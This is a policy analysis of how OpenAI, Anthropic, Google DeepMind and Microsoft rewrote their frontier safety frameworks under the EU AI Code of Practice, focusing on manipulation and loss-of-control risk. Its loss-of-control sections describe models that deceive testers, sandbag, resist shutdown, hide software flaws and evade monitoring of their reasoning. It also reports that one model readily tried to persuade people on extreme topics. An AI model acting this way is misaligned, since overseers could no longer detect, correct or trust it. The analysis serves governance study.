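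Papadatos names two further weaknesses. The Code does not cover models that a company uses only for its own research, where some of the risk of losing control arises, and fines may not deter companies that already spend far more than they earn. Having a model removed from the market is probably a greater threat to such a company, though the Commission would presumably be more reluctant to order it.

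Campos called the removal of whistleblower rules from the last draft one of the Code's biggest failures, and guessed that a large company had objected to them. The chairs instead asked the AI Office to set up its own whistleblower channel, which it had done by the time enforcement began.

In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that took part in the drafting, welcomes the rules on external evaluators and incident reports. But it asks for more detail on how external evaluations should work, legal protection for the evaluators, and clearer rules on what companies should publish and when.

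Campos also expected the least careful companies to do the minimum they could get away with. He thought the EU would struggle to stop them on its own, so the Code would raise the standard of the best companies more than that of the worst. One would expect the opposite if the Code only wrote down what the leading companies already did, because the companies doing the least would then have the most to change.

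### Where the two sides disagree

Some of the dispute is only about what to compare the Code with. The precedents that Stelling and colleagues found across the industry are compatible with Papadatos's point that no single company fully covered all four risks. Other disagreements are about what companies would do after signing, and Campos made a prediction that is specific enough to test: companies would have to fulfil roughly three quarters of the commitments by mid-2026. The main questions that evidence could settle are these:

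- Do the documents that signatories wrote for the Code contain commitments that their policies of July 2025 lacked, or do they mostly rearrange the old ones?
- Do signatories now test for manipulation and loss of control and set thresholds for them, or do they only mention these risks?
- Do they estimate the probability and severity of harm in a way that affects their decisions, and do external evaluators test models that nobody outside the company would otherwise have tested?
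- Has any signatory tightened its security, or given someone new authority over risk, because of the Code?
- Does the AI Office receive information that companies did not previously give to any government, and has it made a company change something as a result?
- Has a signatory delayed, restricted or withheld a model that it would otherwise have released as planned?
- Did signatories without a mature safety policy change more than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, or less?
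- Does Meta, which did not sign, now do less than comparable signatories?
- Where practices did change, would the AI Act alone have had the same effect, or SB 53, the Californian law that has required published safety frameworks and incident reports since January 2026?

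## How companies rewrote their safety documents after signing

Between September 2025 and May 2026, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI published new or revised safety documents. Anthropic and OpenAI each kept a voluntary policy and wrote a second document to address their legal duties, while Google DeepMind and Microsoft each continued revising a single document.

### When the documents appeared

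The AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models began on 2 August 2025, but most of the new documents came much later. Google DeepMind revised its safety document that September, but in November the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) still used OpenAI's and Anthropic's spring policies in its comparison. Anthropic published its compliance document in December, Microsoft its revision in February 2026, and Google DeepMind its next version in April. OpenAI's legal document appeared on 28 May 2026, almost ten months after the duties began.

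The Code sets deadlines for approving a Framework and sending it to the AI Office, but none for publishing a summary, even where one is required. A delay like OpenAI's is therefore not necessarily a breach. Companies that released systemic-risk models in the autumn of 2025 should have had a Framework by then, whether or not the public could see it. The publication dates show when outsiders could first read a company's commitments, which may be well after the company started following them.

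The dates also fit other explanations at least as well as they fit the start of the EU duties. Anthropic published just before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI published about two months before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all issued fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. Meta has not signed the Code, so signing cannot be the whole explanation. The institute also thought the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

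### OpenAI's second document

OpenAI's new *Frontier Governance Framework* has the most explicit link to the Code. OpenAI calls it the "publicly available summary" of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code. It is also the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish. OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, also remains in force.

The new document closely follows the Code's order. It covers identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, defining risk tiers and choosing safeguards, followed by security, Model Reports and responsibility. In August 2025, METR had published an example framework, drawn mainly from the Code, that starts with the same steps. A company simply updating its Preparedness Framework would have been unlikely to arrive at this structure.

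Much of the content predates the new structure. The upper two of the three tiers for cyberattacks and for CBRN weapons repeat, almost word for word, the "High" and "Critical" thresholds in the April 2025 Preparedness Framework. For example, a model reaches the second CBRN tier if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI added a lower tier for less capable models but did not move the two existing thresholds.

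Three differences from the Preparedness Framework seem more substantial.

- OpenAI added harmful manipulation and a broader category of loss of control, though it calls its work on the first, and most of its tiers for the second, exploratory.
- It lowered the severity of harm at which a risk counts. The new document includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework was about harms to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The lower figures come from SB 53, so this change is Californian in origin.
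- It left out the Preparedness Framework's exception for cases where competitors take fewer precautions. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures have reduced it sufficiently.

The document is only a summary and omits some of what a full Framework must contain. OpenAI does not publish the required forecasts of when its models will reach a higher tier or state which tier its current models are in. The summary's tables describe each tier, with examples of what a model in it could do, but do not specify the safeguards each tier requires. The AI Office should have all of this if OpenAI is complying with the Code. Outsiders have to piece it together from the Preparedness Framework and the system cards.

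When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new document applies the relevant parts of the framework to specific legal obligations. In the document, OpenAI describes those obligations as a baseline and keeps the Preparedness Framework for developing its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. It also plans to assess the new document at least every 12 months and to publish a changelog within 30 days of any material update.

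### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) announced the company's Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before the act (SB 53) took effect. The announcement does not mention the EU, although Anthropic wrote that the framework would serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements".

Two months later Anthropic said more specifically that it addresses the requirements of the EU Code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier models, through public documents including the Frontier Compliance Framework. The framework is therefore fairly clearly part of how Anthropic complies with the Code. OpenAI calls its own document a summary of its Safety and Security Framework, but Anthropic does not describe the Frontier Compliance Framework that way in these statements.

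According to the announcement, the framework sets out tiers for evaluating models, safeguards, protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents. It covers cyberattacks, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a page on the company's safety commitments, also listed harmful manipulation. Anthropic probably extended the framework in between, though the announcement's list may have been incomplete. Anthropic described much of the framework in the announcement as an evolution of practices it had followed for years, which supports the view that legal documents of this kind mostly record what companies already do.

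Anthropic made the larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the version in force when the Code came out (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks below acceptable levels. The rewritten policy no longer contains that commitment in the same form.

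The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that the overall danger depends on several developers. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, in its view, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

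Anthropic replaced the old commitment with three main things:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap contains public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic intends to grade its progress on them openly, but it does not treat them as hard commitments.
- Risk Reports assess the overall level of risk from its models and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic publishes them with some redactions and wants outside experts to review them.
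- A set of conditional promises depends on competitors. For instance, if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, slightly favoured the rewrite in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It argued that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. But it also thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies reacted.

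Nothing in Anthropic's account of the rewrite suggests that the Code prompted it. The changelog in Anthropic's policy gives a reason for most changes, and none of the reasons is the Code. The same is true of the four further versions that followed between April and July 2026. The first clarified the threshold for automated research. The second gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose Anthropic's board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. The third revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The fourth, among other changes, changed internal access to fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

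Anthropic's voluntary policy had five versions in less than five months, which is a lot for a document the public uses to know what to expect from a company. Anthropic logged every change publicly, and several changes made the policy more precise. But anyone who relied on the voluntary policy alone would have had to reread it almost every month to stay up to date.

### Google's single document

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, the one that added harmful manipulation, on 22 September 2025. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026. Its list of changes has six entries:

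- Google introduced a "Tracked Capability Level" for CBRN weapons, a lower threshold for harm that would be significant but not severe.
- It merged misalignment, which it had treated as a separate exploratory area, with automated AI research, and set a lower threshold there too.
- It raised the recommended security for models that reach its CBRN, cyberattack or manipulation thresholds.
- It described its risk management process in more detail.
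- It added a description of its internal governance.
- It added a glossary.

In the spring of 2026, Google and OpenAI both extended their safety documents to cover less extreme harms. OpenAI took its figures from SB 53, while Google did not cite any law as a reason for the change.

It is hard to establish whether version 3.1 also serves as Google's public summary under the Code. Google does not describe it as one, and the text never mentions the Code or the AI Act. That omission is weak evidence, though, because the text does not discuss SB 53 either, and that law requires large developers to publish a framework. SB 53 appears only in a footnote, which lists Anthropic's announcement of its SB 53 compliance framework among the publications that informed Google's framework.

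The wording of version 3.1 suggests that Google wrote it with the Code in mind. Google will reassess a new version of a model if its capabilities could "materially undermine" the justification for considering the model's risks acceptable. OpenAI uses nearly the same phrase for updates to its Model Reports, and both companies seem to have taken it from the Code. Google also reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to doubt that the framework is adequate or that the company is following it. The Code requires a similar check. The short new passage on governance allocates responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", which is close to the Code's eighth commitment.

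Other parts of the document do not look like a summary of duties under the Code. Google "aims" to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical threshold and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but the Code requires it to send the AI Office a Model Report on every systemic-risk model, whether or not the model is dangerous. The document also doesn't forecast when Google's models will reach the next threshold. If Google is complying with the Code, it must be giving the AI Office more information than this document contains.

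Google most likely revised its existing framework with the Code and other laws in mind, and gives the AI Office a fuller version or supplements. The public document could still count as a summary, since the Code does not require a company to label it as one. This is a guess, since neither Google nor the AI Office has made a statement about it.

Under its revised policy, as under the older one, Google considers what other companies' models can do when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards is already public, Google may conclude that its own model adds little danger. The Code lets companies set their own acceptance criteria, so Google can probably defend this, but the AI Office might disagree if Google justified a dangerous model mainly on the grounds that a rival had released one first.

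### Microsoft's change log

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same title as OpenAI's document but a different history. Microsoft first published it in February 2025 to fulfil the promises it had made in Seoul, and updated it a year later. The change log describes the new version as a one-year update "following finalization" of the EU Code, the RAISE Act and SB 53. It lists these changes:

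| Change in the log | What the February 2026 text contains |
|---|---|
| Adds harmful manipulation and loss of control | Both are now tracked, but Microsoft is still researching how to test for them and what risk to accept |
| Adjusts the update schedule to regulatory obligations | A discussion of possible improvements at least every 12 months; publication of material revisions within 30 days |
| Aligns the scope with regulations | An initial screening of every model covered by frontier rules in laws such as the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
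| Adjusts how often in-depth assessments recur, in line with emerging industry standards | A new in-depth assessment if a deployed model's risk profile changes materially |
| Defines "substantially fine-tuned" models | Models, including other companies', whose fine-tuning used more than a third of the base model's computing power |
| Makes other edits for clarity and transparency | The log does not list them individually |

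This is the clearest public statement by a signatory that the Code was an occasion for rewriting its safety policy. It does not isolate the Code's effect, because Microsoft names three legal texts together and does not attribute any change to a particular one. The definition of fine-tuned models suggests EU influence more than the others do. If Microsoft does not know how much computing power was used to train another company's base model, it falls back on a third of the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. However, the Code only adopts that threshold from the Act.

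The words "adjusting" and "aligning" also appear in the log, but they do not indicate whether a rule became stricter. A company that reviews its policy more often than the law requires can align with the law by reviewing it less often. The change in the first row of the table clearly extends the policy, and so does the definition of fine-tuned models. The log alone is not enough to tell whether the schedules became stricter.

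Judging by the public text, Microsoft adopted the Code's list of risks but not its approach to measuring them. The Code requires measurable tiers, but Microsoft still uses qualitative thresholds, which it defends as more flexible while methods for assessing risk are immature. For example, it rates a model as high-risk if the model gives "meaningful uplift" to a moderately skilled person trying to make a known CBRN weapon, without specifying a test result that would count as meaningful. The Framework Microsoft gives the AI Office may have more exact thresholds.

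### A firm minimum or a separate track

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their legal document covers what regulators require, while their voluntary policy sets out what the company thinks best. Anthropic adds that its voluntary policy may go beyond the law "or otherwise" differ from it, so Anthropic does not promise that the policy will always be the stricter of the two.

On a favourable reading, the legal document sets minimum duties that stay in place even if a company experiments with its own policy or weakens it. Anthropic argued similarly in December 2025 that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. Two months later, it openly gave up one of its own central commitments, partly because of competition. The Code's rule against going ahead when risks are unacceptable still applies to Anthropic, whatever its competitors do. OpenAI's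 legal document likewise omits the competitor exception found in its Preparedness Framework.

In these cases, a legal text keeps a minimum requirement in place where a voluntary policy does not, but that minimum is only as strict as the company's own acceptance criteria.

A more sceptical reading is that keeping two documents lets companies separate their legal duties from how they actually work. Anthropic's description of its own policy is some evidence for this. Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy its "internal guidebook", and writes there that it wants to keep the policy focused on its most central measures and deal with other legal requirements in separate documents. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, while cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear weapons, and manipulation are covered in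 the compliance framework. At OpenAI, safety staff can propose updates to the new document, but the legal department oversees them and decides which are necessary.

Regulators can hold a company to what it writes in a legal document, so companies also have an incentive to write that document cautiously and put their more ambitious promises where breaking them has no legal consequences. This could be good for safety if it makes companies more willing to set themselves difficult goals, but it could also leave the most important promises unenforceable.

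For OpenAI, the sceptical reading is too strong where the legal document and the Preparedness Framework overlap. Their thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks are nearly identical, so one set of tests can serve for both. OpenAI also relies on its existing Safety Advisory Group when it justifies a release, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of its deployment decisions. It would be hard to follow one document and ignore the other. In these areas, the main change is that a regulator can now object if OpenAI departs from thresholds it chose itself.

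The sceptical reading is more plausible for risks that appear only in the legal document. A company could describe such a risk for the AI Office while its safety teams keep working from the voluntary policy. The documents alone are not enough to tell whether this is happening, because it depends on whether the company tests for these risks and acts on the results.

Google and Microsoft avoid this problem because their staff have only one public policy to follow. But with a single document, readers cannot easily tell which promises the company regards as legal duties and which it feels free to drop.

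## Manipulation and loss of control as required risk categories

Every signatory must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Companies already had the most developed policies on the first two, so if the Code widened what companies assess, the change should be easiest to find in manipulation and loss of control. The table shows what four leading companies' policies covered when the Code came out.

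| Company | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Threshold | No threshold | Threshold for automated AI research only | Not covered |
| OpenAI | Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons; nuclear and radiological weapons under research | Thresholds | Thresholds for AI self-improvement; related abilities under research | Dropped in April 2025 |
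| Google DeepMind | Threshold | Thresholds | Thresholds for automated AI research; exploratory levels for deceptive reasoning | Not covered |
| Microsoft | Thresholds | Thresholds | Thresholds for advanced autonomy only | Not covered |

The last row relies on the change log in Microsoft's 2026 framework, which names manipulation and loss of control as the only new categories.

Anthropic and OpenAI had even set similar thresholds for bioweapons. Anthropic's threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use CBRN weapons, which is close to OpenAI's "High" threshold. None of the four policies had a comparable threshold for manipulation.

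### What the Code requires for these risks

For most systemic risks, a signatory that finds risk tiers unsuitable can use other criteria to decide what is acceptable. The text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces does not allow this for the four compulsory risks, which include manipulation. Even a company that considers manipulation too vague to measure must therefore define measurable tiers for it and assess the model against them before placing it on the market.

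Under the Code's definition, harmful manipulation can target large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", so a model that manipulates a single minister could count. The definition emphasizes long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

Loss of control is a broader risk, and it can arise when a model deceives people, copies itself, seeks power, resists changes to its goals or improves AI systems on its own. Companies with thresholds for automated AI research therefore already covered part of it.

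*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that some members of the European Parliament complained that the draft Code had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final Code requires companies to assess the risk of manipulation and mentions that manipulation could undermine democratic processes. Other risks to democracy remain on a longer list of examples that companies draw on when looking for further systemic risks.

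### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), introduced five criteria for tracking a risk. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not go through the criteria one by one, but it referred to its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of casualties or huge economic damage, and argued that many of the problems need systemic or societal solutions. Persuasion could easily fail such a test, because influence campaigns usually work slowly, seldom kill anyone directly, and existed long before chatbots.

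OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) pointed to three other measures in place of the category: the company's rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models for this risk before release.

Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that persuasion had not even become a "research category". The second is the better criticism of OpenAI's reasoning, because OpenAI created research categories for risks that fail the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and it put nuclear weapons there. Failing the criteria therefore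 does not explain why persuasion was left out of the research categories too.

### How companies now treat manipulation

All four companies now list harmful manipulation, but only Google has published a threshold for it in the documents discussed here.

OpenAI brought manipulation back as a risk category in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. Its definition covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, but does not mention high-stakes decision-makers. The framework has a table of three tiers for each of the other three risks, but for manipulation it has a short paragraph in which OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and refers to "this risk tier" without describing one. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but writes that it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation.

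OpenAI also argues that many manipulation risks are best addressed by measures such as monitoring after release, "rather than model evaluations before deployment". This is close to its position in April 2025, when it removed the category. In public, at least, OpenAI has since restored the category but kept most of that earlier approach.

Microsoft added manipulation in February 2026 and has no thresholds for it either. Microsoft rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical by comparing test results with its thresholds, and a high or critical rating triggers further safeguards. Without thresholds for manipulation, it has no published basis for rating that capability.

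The screening before this rating uses general benchmarks in areas such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. None of these measures persuasion directly, so the screening is of little help in assessing manipulation risk. Microsoft bans the use of its AI services for intentional manipulation. Unlike OpenAI, it also says it is researching how to evaluate the risk before release, so it has not rejected such tests in principle.

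Google DeepMind added a "Critical Capability Level" for manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts" over the course of their interactions with it, and this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says the level puts into practice Google's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people.

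A model that reached this level would need a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before Google released it to the public. Google recommends protecting such a model against theft by non-state groups and insiders, but argues against costlier security because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself. Google calls the level exploratory, and its framework does not specify which contexts count as high-stakes or how large a change in beliefs would be substantial. The threshold is more than OpenAI or Microsoft has published, but it is doubtful that its public wording alone is "measurable" in the Code's sense.

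Anthropic's position is harder to judge. It did not list manipulation when it announced its compliance framework in December 2025, but its July 2026 summary of the framework includes it. The summary also refers to tiers for the listed risks, so Anthropic probably has tiers for manipulation, but the summary does not describe them. Anthropic's voluntary policy still has no threshold for manipulation.

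### How companies now treat loss of control

In July 2025, OpenAI already had substantial material on loss of control, but it was scattered. It was researching whether models could act alone for long periods, copy themselves and resist shutdown, undermine their safeguards, or deliberately underperform in tests ("sandbagging"). It had thresholds only for self-improvement. A model would reach the higher threshold if, for example, it let OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months.

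The 2026 document combines autonomy, deception and unauthorised action in three tiers:

- At Tier 1, a model reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but not at the level of an expert. It deceives people only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting.
- At Tier 2, it is broadly equivalent to an expert on long, complex tasks. It can also reliably avoid detection across a variety of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning. One of OpenAI's examples is a model that hides flaws in software so well that they survive expert review.
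- At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. Monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

These tiers add to the earlier policy, which set no levels for deception or evasion. But each tier combines general competence with stealth, and the two may not develop together. A model could match an expert programmer well before it could reliably fool a monitor, and OpenAI does not explain which tier such a model would be in.

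The other problem is that a Tier 2 model is, by definition, good at evading tests, so a test that finds nothing could mean that the model is harmless or that it has hidden what it can do. The Code addresses this by requiring testing methods that minimise the risk of deception by the model. OpenAI partly addresses it by treating any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also says that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

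Google applies the same caution to the threshold itself. Its framework in force in July 2025 covered "deceptive alignment" with exploratory warning levels for deceptive reasoning (Google DeepMind, 2025). The September 2025 revision extended this approach to models that might interfere with operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them, which is nearly the Code's definition of loss of control. The revision also extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

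Since April 2026, Google has had a lower threshold called "Stealth and Situational Awareness". A model reaches this threshold if it understands its surroundings and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from the model's use inside the company. If Google finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. Google can also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

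Microsoft is still researching methods for both manipulation and loss of control, but its thresholds for advanced autonomy partly cover loss of control. For instance, a model is high-risk if it can complete a range of tasks that would take a person several days. But these thresholds measure how much a model can do alone, and a very capable model may still be easy to direct and shut down.

Anthropic's compliance framework has covered sabotage and loss of control since December 2025. In July 2025, its voluntary policy had a threshold only for automated AI research, but it now also has one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Both documents therefore address loss of control, but only the compliance framework covers manipulation. Similarly, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers self-improvement and several kinds of evasion, but persuasion is a risk category only in its compliance document.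 Companies were already working on loss of control for their own reasons, so the Code's effect is easier to see in how they treat manipulation.

### Tests of Gemini 3 Pro and its competitors

Google tested for manipulation soon after adding the category. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) appeared that November, two months after the new threshold. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk areas, alongside CBRN, cybersecurity and automated AI research, and includes an exploratory approach to misalignment. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) wrote that it bases its testing of models for this risk, including Gemini 3 Pro, on its manipulation evaluations.

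Under Google's framework, staff first identify scenarios in which a model could cause severe harm, then run "early warning evaluations" based on them before a new model's first external release. They compare the results with an alert threshold, which Google designs to flag models that may reach the critical level before the next assessment. If a model crosses the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response. It can strengthen safeguards, or raise the alert threshold if it concludes that the model is still far from dangerous.

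An outside study of the same model, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), tested whether it and other recent models would try to persuade people on harmful topics, such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse, when asked. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, and the researchers did not need any tricks to get around its safeguards.

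Google was therefore the company with a published threshold for manipulation, and its model did worst on this test. Google's threshold concerns how far a model can change what people think and do, while Kowal and colleagues measured whether a model is willing to try. The result does not contradict Google's own assessment, because a willing model may not be especially persuasive.

But willingness also matters under the Code, which requires signatories to assess a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities, and to test whether the safeguards they rely on work. The result is also a reason not to judge companies by their lists of risks. OpenAI's models refused the extreme requests even though OpenAI had no manipulation category at the time, and a company can add the category without training its model to refuse.

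The Code has had less effect on loss-of-control testing. Google has done work on misalignment. Anthropic writes that its adversarial testing covers deception, and it lists METR and the UK and US government institutes among its outside testers. Some of these evaluators were already testing models before the Code was published.

### Whether testing manipulation before release is useful

OpenAI's preference for monitoring has some outside support. An AI safety researcher unaffiliated with OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that manipulation is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than bioweapons or cyberattacks. The researcher thought it reasonable to address manipulation through terms of service. Microsoft similarly observes that persuasion risks often come from the specific product and conversation in which people use a model.

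This argument has some merit. A laboratory study can measure whether a conversation changed someone's mind, but not whether thousands of such conversations would change an election. Persuasion can also be good for people. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. A high score on a persuasion test is therefore not evidence of danger in the way that a high score on a bioweapons test is.

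These points show that a test cannot establish how dangerous a model is, but they are weak reasons not to test at all. The Code allows rough estimates and does not require a forecast of an election result. Its examples of suitable methods include simulations and studies of how much a model helps the people who use it. The test by Kowal and colleagues found a large difference between competing models without data on real-world use, so a developer could run something similar before release.

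Monitoring also has limits. A company can monitor accounts on its own services, but not people who run a downloaded copy of the model. It can also detect an influence campaign without learning whether the campaign changed anyone's mind, which an experiment can measure. If the campaign is about an election, the company may detect it too late.

OpenAI could still argue for light testing, because the Code says that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. Arguing for no testing would be much harder, because the Code treats monitoring as an addition to testing. The AI Office seems to read it the same way. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Office told signatories that data on real-world use can "complement" pre-release evaluations.

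The Office may not expect finished methods yet. Its previous meeting with the signatories had covered a more basic question, how to identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. OpenAI and Microsoft may also have given the Office unpublished tiers. If they did not submit any, their treatment of manipulation falls short of what they signed, even if their doubts about the science are reasonable.

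## Risk estimates and outside testing before release

Before releasing a model, a signatory to the Code must test it for dangerous abilities, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether that risk is acceptable. In most cases, it must also have outsiders test the model before release.

### From scenario to decision

During development, a signatory runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power. It must complete a full assessment before it places the model on the market. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the assessment of each systemic risk goes roughly like this:

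1. The company writes scenarios that describe how the model could lead to the harm.
2. It gathers information from other sources, such as past incidents, interviews with experts and studies of rival models.
3. It tests the model, partly through open-ended exploration that might reveal unexpected abilities. The testers must get at least as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could, for example by giving it tools, more computing time or extra training. They also test whether the safeguards hold up under attack.
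4. It models the risk by tracing the steps that lead from the model to the harm.
5. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
6. It compares the results with the risk tiers in its Framework and adds a safety margin. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that understate what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around.
7. It goes ahead if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards, restricts the model or holds it back, and then repeats the assessment.

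A company can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies. It must state in its Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the model at full capability, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

Before the Code, companies compared test scores with a capability threshold. The Code keeps that threshold as a risk tier, but signatories must also estimate the risk and explain why the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable.

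### One biological risk assessed both ways

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows the threshold method in detail. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it had to decide whether the model had reached its "High" threshold for biology, meaning it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI assumes that a lack of laboratory skill is one of a novice's main obstacles, so it ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and set an "indicative threshold" for each based on how well human experts do.

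| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to look up | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, which can make them look less capable than they are, so it also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. By that score, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. For the Critical threshold, which concerns novel threats and fully automated production, OpenAI used four tests of biological design. Astra did not reach the threshold on any of them, so OpenAI did not treat it as Critical.

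These results determine which safeguards OpenAI's policy requires, but they do not show how likely someone is to use Astra to make a weapon, or how many people would die if they did. The following invented numbers illustrate how a company could estimate both under the Code.

Suppose ten people with basic training seriously try to make a known pathogen each year. Without AI, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, but with a model without safeguards the chance rises to 21 in 1,000. The model adds 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 successful attempts a year, or one every five years. If safeguards prevent 95 percent of these, 0.01 a year remain, or one a century. At 1,000 deaths per attack, the remaining attacks would cause ten expected deaths a year.

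If the company's limit is one extra attack in 50 years (0.02 a year), the model passes. But if the safeguards turn out to prevent only 85 percent of the extra attacks, the model adds 0.03 attacks a year, or one every 33 years, and fails. A safety margin wide enough to cover this possibility would force the company to improve its safeguards or restrict the release.

Such a margin should reflect evidence like that from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that tested Astra before release. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2 percent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI argues that an attacker would probably need repeated help with several steps, so the refusal rate is not the share of attacks that the safeguards would prevent. But a company that assumed 95 percent would have to explain the difference.

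Most of the inputs to this method are guesses. Nobody knows how many people try to make pathogens each year, and a test score cannot be converted precisely into a chance of success. A company could make almost any model pass by choosing convenient assumptions. But it has to write those assumptions down, so the AI Office can challenge each one.

The Code also accepts estimates in words, so a company could call the probability "unlikely" and the impact "high". If it then released every model that scored below the next tier, as it would have done anyway, the estimate would not have changed any release decision.

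### What companies publish about their estimates

OpenAI says it makes estimates for three risks, but it is unclear what it counts as an estimate. In its compliance document, OpenAI writes that it estimates systemic risks "where appropriate and practicable" using risk tiers, which describe what a model can do, so it may regard assigning a model to a tier as a kind of estimate. The Code lets companies build risk estimates into their tiers, but a tier defined only by capability does not show how likely the harm is.

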